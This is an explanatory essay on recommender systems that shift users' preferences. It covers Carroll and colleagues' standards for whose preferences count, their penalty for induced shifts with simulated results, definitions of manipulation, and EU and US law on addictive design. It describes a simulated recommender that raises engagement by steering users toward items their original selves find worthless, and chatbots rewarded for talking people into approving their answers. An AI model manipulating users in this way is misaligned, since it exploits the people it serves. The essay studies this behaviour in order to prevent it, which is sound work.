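They compare eight standards for what a system should maximise. Applied to Bob before his conversion, with three recommendations to make, the standards give these results:

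| Standard | Whose ratings count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Bob's at each moment | The system converts him | Approval that the system produced outweighs his earlier objection |
| Final | Bob's at the end | The system converts him | Any change is fine if he ends up approving |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | The system leaves him alone | It locks in whatever he wanted first |
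| Natural | Those he would have had without the system | The system leaves him alone | The system can't help him do better than he would have done anyway |
| Current, without influence | Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | The system leaves him alone | It may rule out nearly every action |
| Short-sighted | Bob's now, for the next step only | The system leaves him alone | It still rewards clickbait |
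| Privileged | Those of one version of Bob | It depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
| Agreed | Every version must like the plan at least as much as inaction | The system leaves him alone | Often only inaction passes |

The final standard has some appeal because people often understand a choice better afterwards. But it resembles the usual practice of training chatbots on people's ratings, which can reward a chatbot for talking someone into approving of its answer.

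Using a person's initial preferences seems safer, and the fix that rewards a recommender for predicted clicks relies on them. But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences. The system would then keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifted away from them for reasons unrelated to the system, it would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist.

Following initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet but hates it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will keep urging him to write. It has changed him, but his new preferences don't count towards its reward.

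Carroll and colleagues propose the agreed standard as a way to permit influence without deciding which version of a person is right. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total rating by the person in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Suppose the recommender could also show Bob a comedy clip that leaves his views alone, and that the original Bob rates it at 15 and the converted Bob at −90. Both prefer the clip to nothing, so it passes. A conspiracy theory fails because the original Bob rates it 110 points below nothing.

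The agreed standard can also block influence that many people would welcome. Suppose an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the sofa. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wishes the trainer would always nudge her. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theory, so the agreed standard forbids the nudge too.

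Many people would want the trainer to act and the recommender to leave Bob alone, though some would find the trainer's nudge paternalistic. No rule that uses only the ratings and the effects of each action can tell the trainer to act and the recommender not to, because the two cases are mathematically identical. A defender of such rules could reply that the ratings leave something out, such as whether Diana would endorse being someone who exercises. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information might separate the cases, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant.

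Platforms could ask users about the changes. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and that platforms could later ask users whether they approve of how they have changed. Neither answer is enough on its own, because the converted Bob would approve of his conversion, and someone who has never enjoyed exercise may not be able to judge in advance what enjoying it would be like. Platforms also have a conflict of interest when users say they want to spend less time on them.

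### Penalising changes before they happen

A designer who has chosen a standard still has to predict how a new recommender will change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this before release:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it predicts each user's next preferences. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
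2. Simulate the same users with the new recommender. The model predicts a choice, adds it to the user's history, predicts the user's new preferences and repeats.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with changes the designer considers safe, and penalise the recommender for departing from them.

They use two safe baselines. One is the user's original preferences. The other is the user's "natural" preferences, defined as those the user would develop with random recommendations. If x is the item a user chooses and u is a list of numbers describing their preferences, the recommender's reward for that item is

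u_now · x + u_original · x + u_natural · x.

An item that appeals only to the changed user therefore earns less than one that the user would have liked anyway.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences are points on a circle. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are at either of two places on the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. Their preferences start elsewhere. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured by each set of preferences, for recommenders trained directly on these users.

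| Recommender | By current preferences | By original preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing users' preferences until they chose items their original selves would have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that reduction as slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree.

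A real firm would have to train and test on a learned model of its users. With such a model, the penalty still worked and reduced engagement by only 14%. The model also ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's combined score, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. It could therefore help a designer choose between two recommenders, but a good score from it would not show that either was safe. The simulation also built in an incentive for recommenders to shift preferences, and real people may change in ways that past clicks don't reveal.

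Penalizing a recommender when users depart from their original preferences removes an incentive to change them, but it also creates some incentive to keep them as they were. Carroll and colleagues accept that a system that froze people's preferences would be undesirable, and they combine several measures partly for that reason.

### What would have happened anyway?

The natural baseline allows people to change, but it is hard to define. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences of someone who could see everything available and choose freely. Random recommendations are a practical substitute because they remove the recommender's control over what users see. In the simulation, though, random recommendations moved users' preferences away from where the other recommenders had been pushing them.

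A chronological feed, a competitor's feed or not using the site could also serve as the baseline, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose a reader who has used the news site's feed for a year is interested in 40% of political stories. The figure would have been 25% with random stories, 30% without the site and 45% with a chronological feed. Depending on the baseline, the site has raised the reader's interest by 15 points, raised it by 10 or lowered it by 5. Better data would make these figures more accurate but wouldn't show which baseline to use.

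What happens naturally may not be good either. Someone's friends might have made them more extreme even without the site, in which case a penalty for departing from the natural path would discourage the site from making them more moderate. Carroll and colleagues point out that such methods still involve value judgements, because someone has to choose the baseline and decide which parts of a person the system should leave alone.

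### Does manipulation require intent?

Most people would agree that a system shouldn't manipulate its users, but manipulation has no agreed definition. Carroll and colleagues identify four elements that definitions use: an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, covertness and harm.

Definitions of manipulation differ in how much intent they require. Susser and colleagues define it as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting their vulnerabilities. For the philosopher Baron, a manipulator must be pursuing some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it, but need not realise that they are manipulating anyone.

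Other definitions are based on what happens to the person. Kenton and colleagues, in earlier work on language agents, do not require intent. Their criteria include whether the influence benefited the system and bypassed the person's rational deliberation. They concede that this could cover a harmless story that plays on the emotions. Zhu and colleagues define manipulation more broadly, as any significant change in preferences, which would include much of education.

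Definitions of manipulation based on effects and those that require intent disagree about many recommenders. Both would probably cover the simulated recommender that polarised its users before showing them partisan stories. But a recommender trained on a fixed log of clicks might make its readers just as hostile without any incentive to do so, and only the effects-based definition could count this as manipulation. The same goes for a recommender that shows a random post and happens to upset a vulnerable user.

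An intent requirement for software needs a definition of intent that doesn't depend on feelings or awareness. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects its objective. But there is no agreed way to measure this, and most proposed tests need access to the system.

Baron's definition suggests looking at the operator instead. If a company releases a system to maximise clicks, knows that such systems can exploit people and never checks whether its own does, it is pursuing an aim and being reckless about the means. The company might then be a manipulator even if its software has no intentions and no employee wanted to exploit anyone.

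Another way to separate manipulation from persuasion is by whether the influence is covert. In Carroll and colleagues' account, someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows about it but doesn't agree has been coerced. On this view, a recommender would be acceptable if the user had asked it to help them learn more maths. But it is unclear how much the user has to know. Almost everyone knows that a feed is personalised, but even its engineers may not know why it showed a particular post. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) adds that some manipulation is open. The target of a guilt trip, for example, may know what is going on.

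### Whose design counts?

The intentions behind a system can conflict. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a court could infer an AI system's intention from its designers, the product's purpose, the user or the foreseeable effects. At the news site, the designers may want clicks while the readers want to be informed, and anyone familiar with such systems could have foreseen that the feed would promote angry stories.

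By Krueger and colleagues' reasoning, steering is cheating only if the score rewards something the designers didn't want. If the operator of a video app wants people to watch for as long as possible and doesn't mind how, an algorithm that turns them into compulsive viewers is doing what the operator wanted. Aligning the algorithm more closely with the operator would then harm viewers more. The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), a report from the European Commission's research service, treats the business model as part of the problem because it gives companies a reason to maximise engagement.

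An operator's intention to steer people does not make the steering wrong either. Google, for example, deliberately tried to make its adverts more worth clicking. Intention affects how much the operator is to blame, but whether the change is acceptable seems to depend more on whether the people affected would agree to it. That again raises the problem of which version of them to ask.

### Intent and effect in law

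Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone was trying to distort behaviour.

But the word "purposefully" may bring back a requirement of intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the Act became law, takes the word to mean that the ban should cover systems that intend to manipulate but not those that do so incidentally. A recommender that learned a manipulative technique during training would be a difficult case, because nobody at the company chose the technique.

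The EU's Digital Services Act puts more weight on effects. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Act, partly because its endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". The commissioner in charge said the Act "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission wants TikTok to change the app and could fine its parent company, ByteDance, up to 6% of global turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

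American courts have approached the issue through negligence, which generally concerns whether a company took reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and that this was a substantial factor in harming a young woman, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The jury awarded her $3 million. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to the Daily Journal.

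The verdict concerned products that people had designed, so the jury didn't need to decide whether an algorithm had learned to change its users. It was also about one person, so it is weak evidence about the average effects that researchers dispute.

Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that, the day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled users about the safety of its platforms. People can't meaningfully consent to an influence if the company has misinformed them about it.

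In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict in the Los Angeles case (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, challenging the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Google had also said it would appeal. Thousands of other lawsuits allege that the platforms are addictive by design, and many claim this was intentional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Verdict Shows Risk Facing Social Media Firms* (2026).

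Intent can be difficult to prove. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who found that American courts treat it as key evidence in cases of deceptive trading, even though most of the relevant laws don't require it. Personalisation adds a further problem, because a company may show every user something different and be unable to reconstruct later what any one of them saw. Under financial law, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

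### Who gets the off switch?

Two EU proposals from the autumn of 2026 would regulate addictive design directly. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act, proposed in September, concerns children. It would add to existing duties under the Digital Services Act, for which the Commission's guidelines already suggest adapting recommender systems to protect minors, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*

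The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would apply to every business that deals with consumers through an online interface. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10(1) would prohibit interfaces designed or run in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Because that wording concerns the likely effect, a business could break the rule unintentionally. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the act would not apply until a year after it enters into force.

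Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would also give people an off switch for addictive features. This partly avoids having to decide for other people which changes are good for them. But Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. Her objection is stronger if a feature changes what people want, because they would then be deciding whether to turn it off after it had already changed them, and someone like the converted Bob would leave his recommender on.

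The industry-friendly think tank ITIF (2026) worries about the opposite problem, that regulators will override choices people are happy with. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that if "compulsive" or "excessive" use makes a feature addictive, books and television might be addictive too. This is a fair objection to any rule based only on time spent, since a person can spend all weekend on a novel and be glad of it. It has less force against a rule that also considers whether people are trying to stop. A platform could let users set a limit when they join and make them wait a day before raising it, which would give their earlier preferences some weight without making them permanent.
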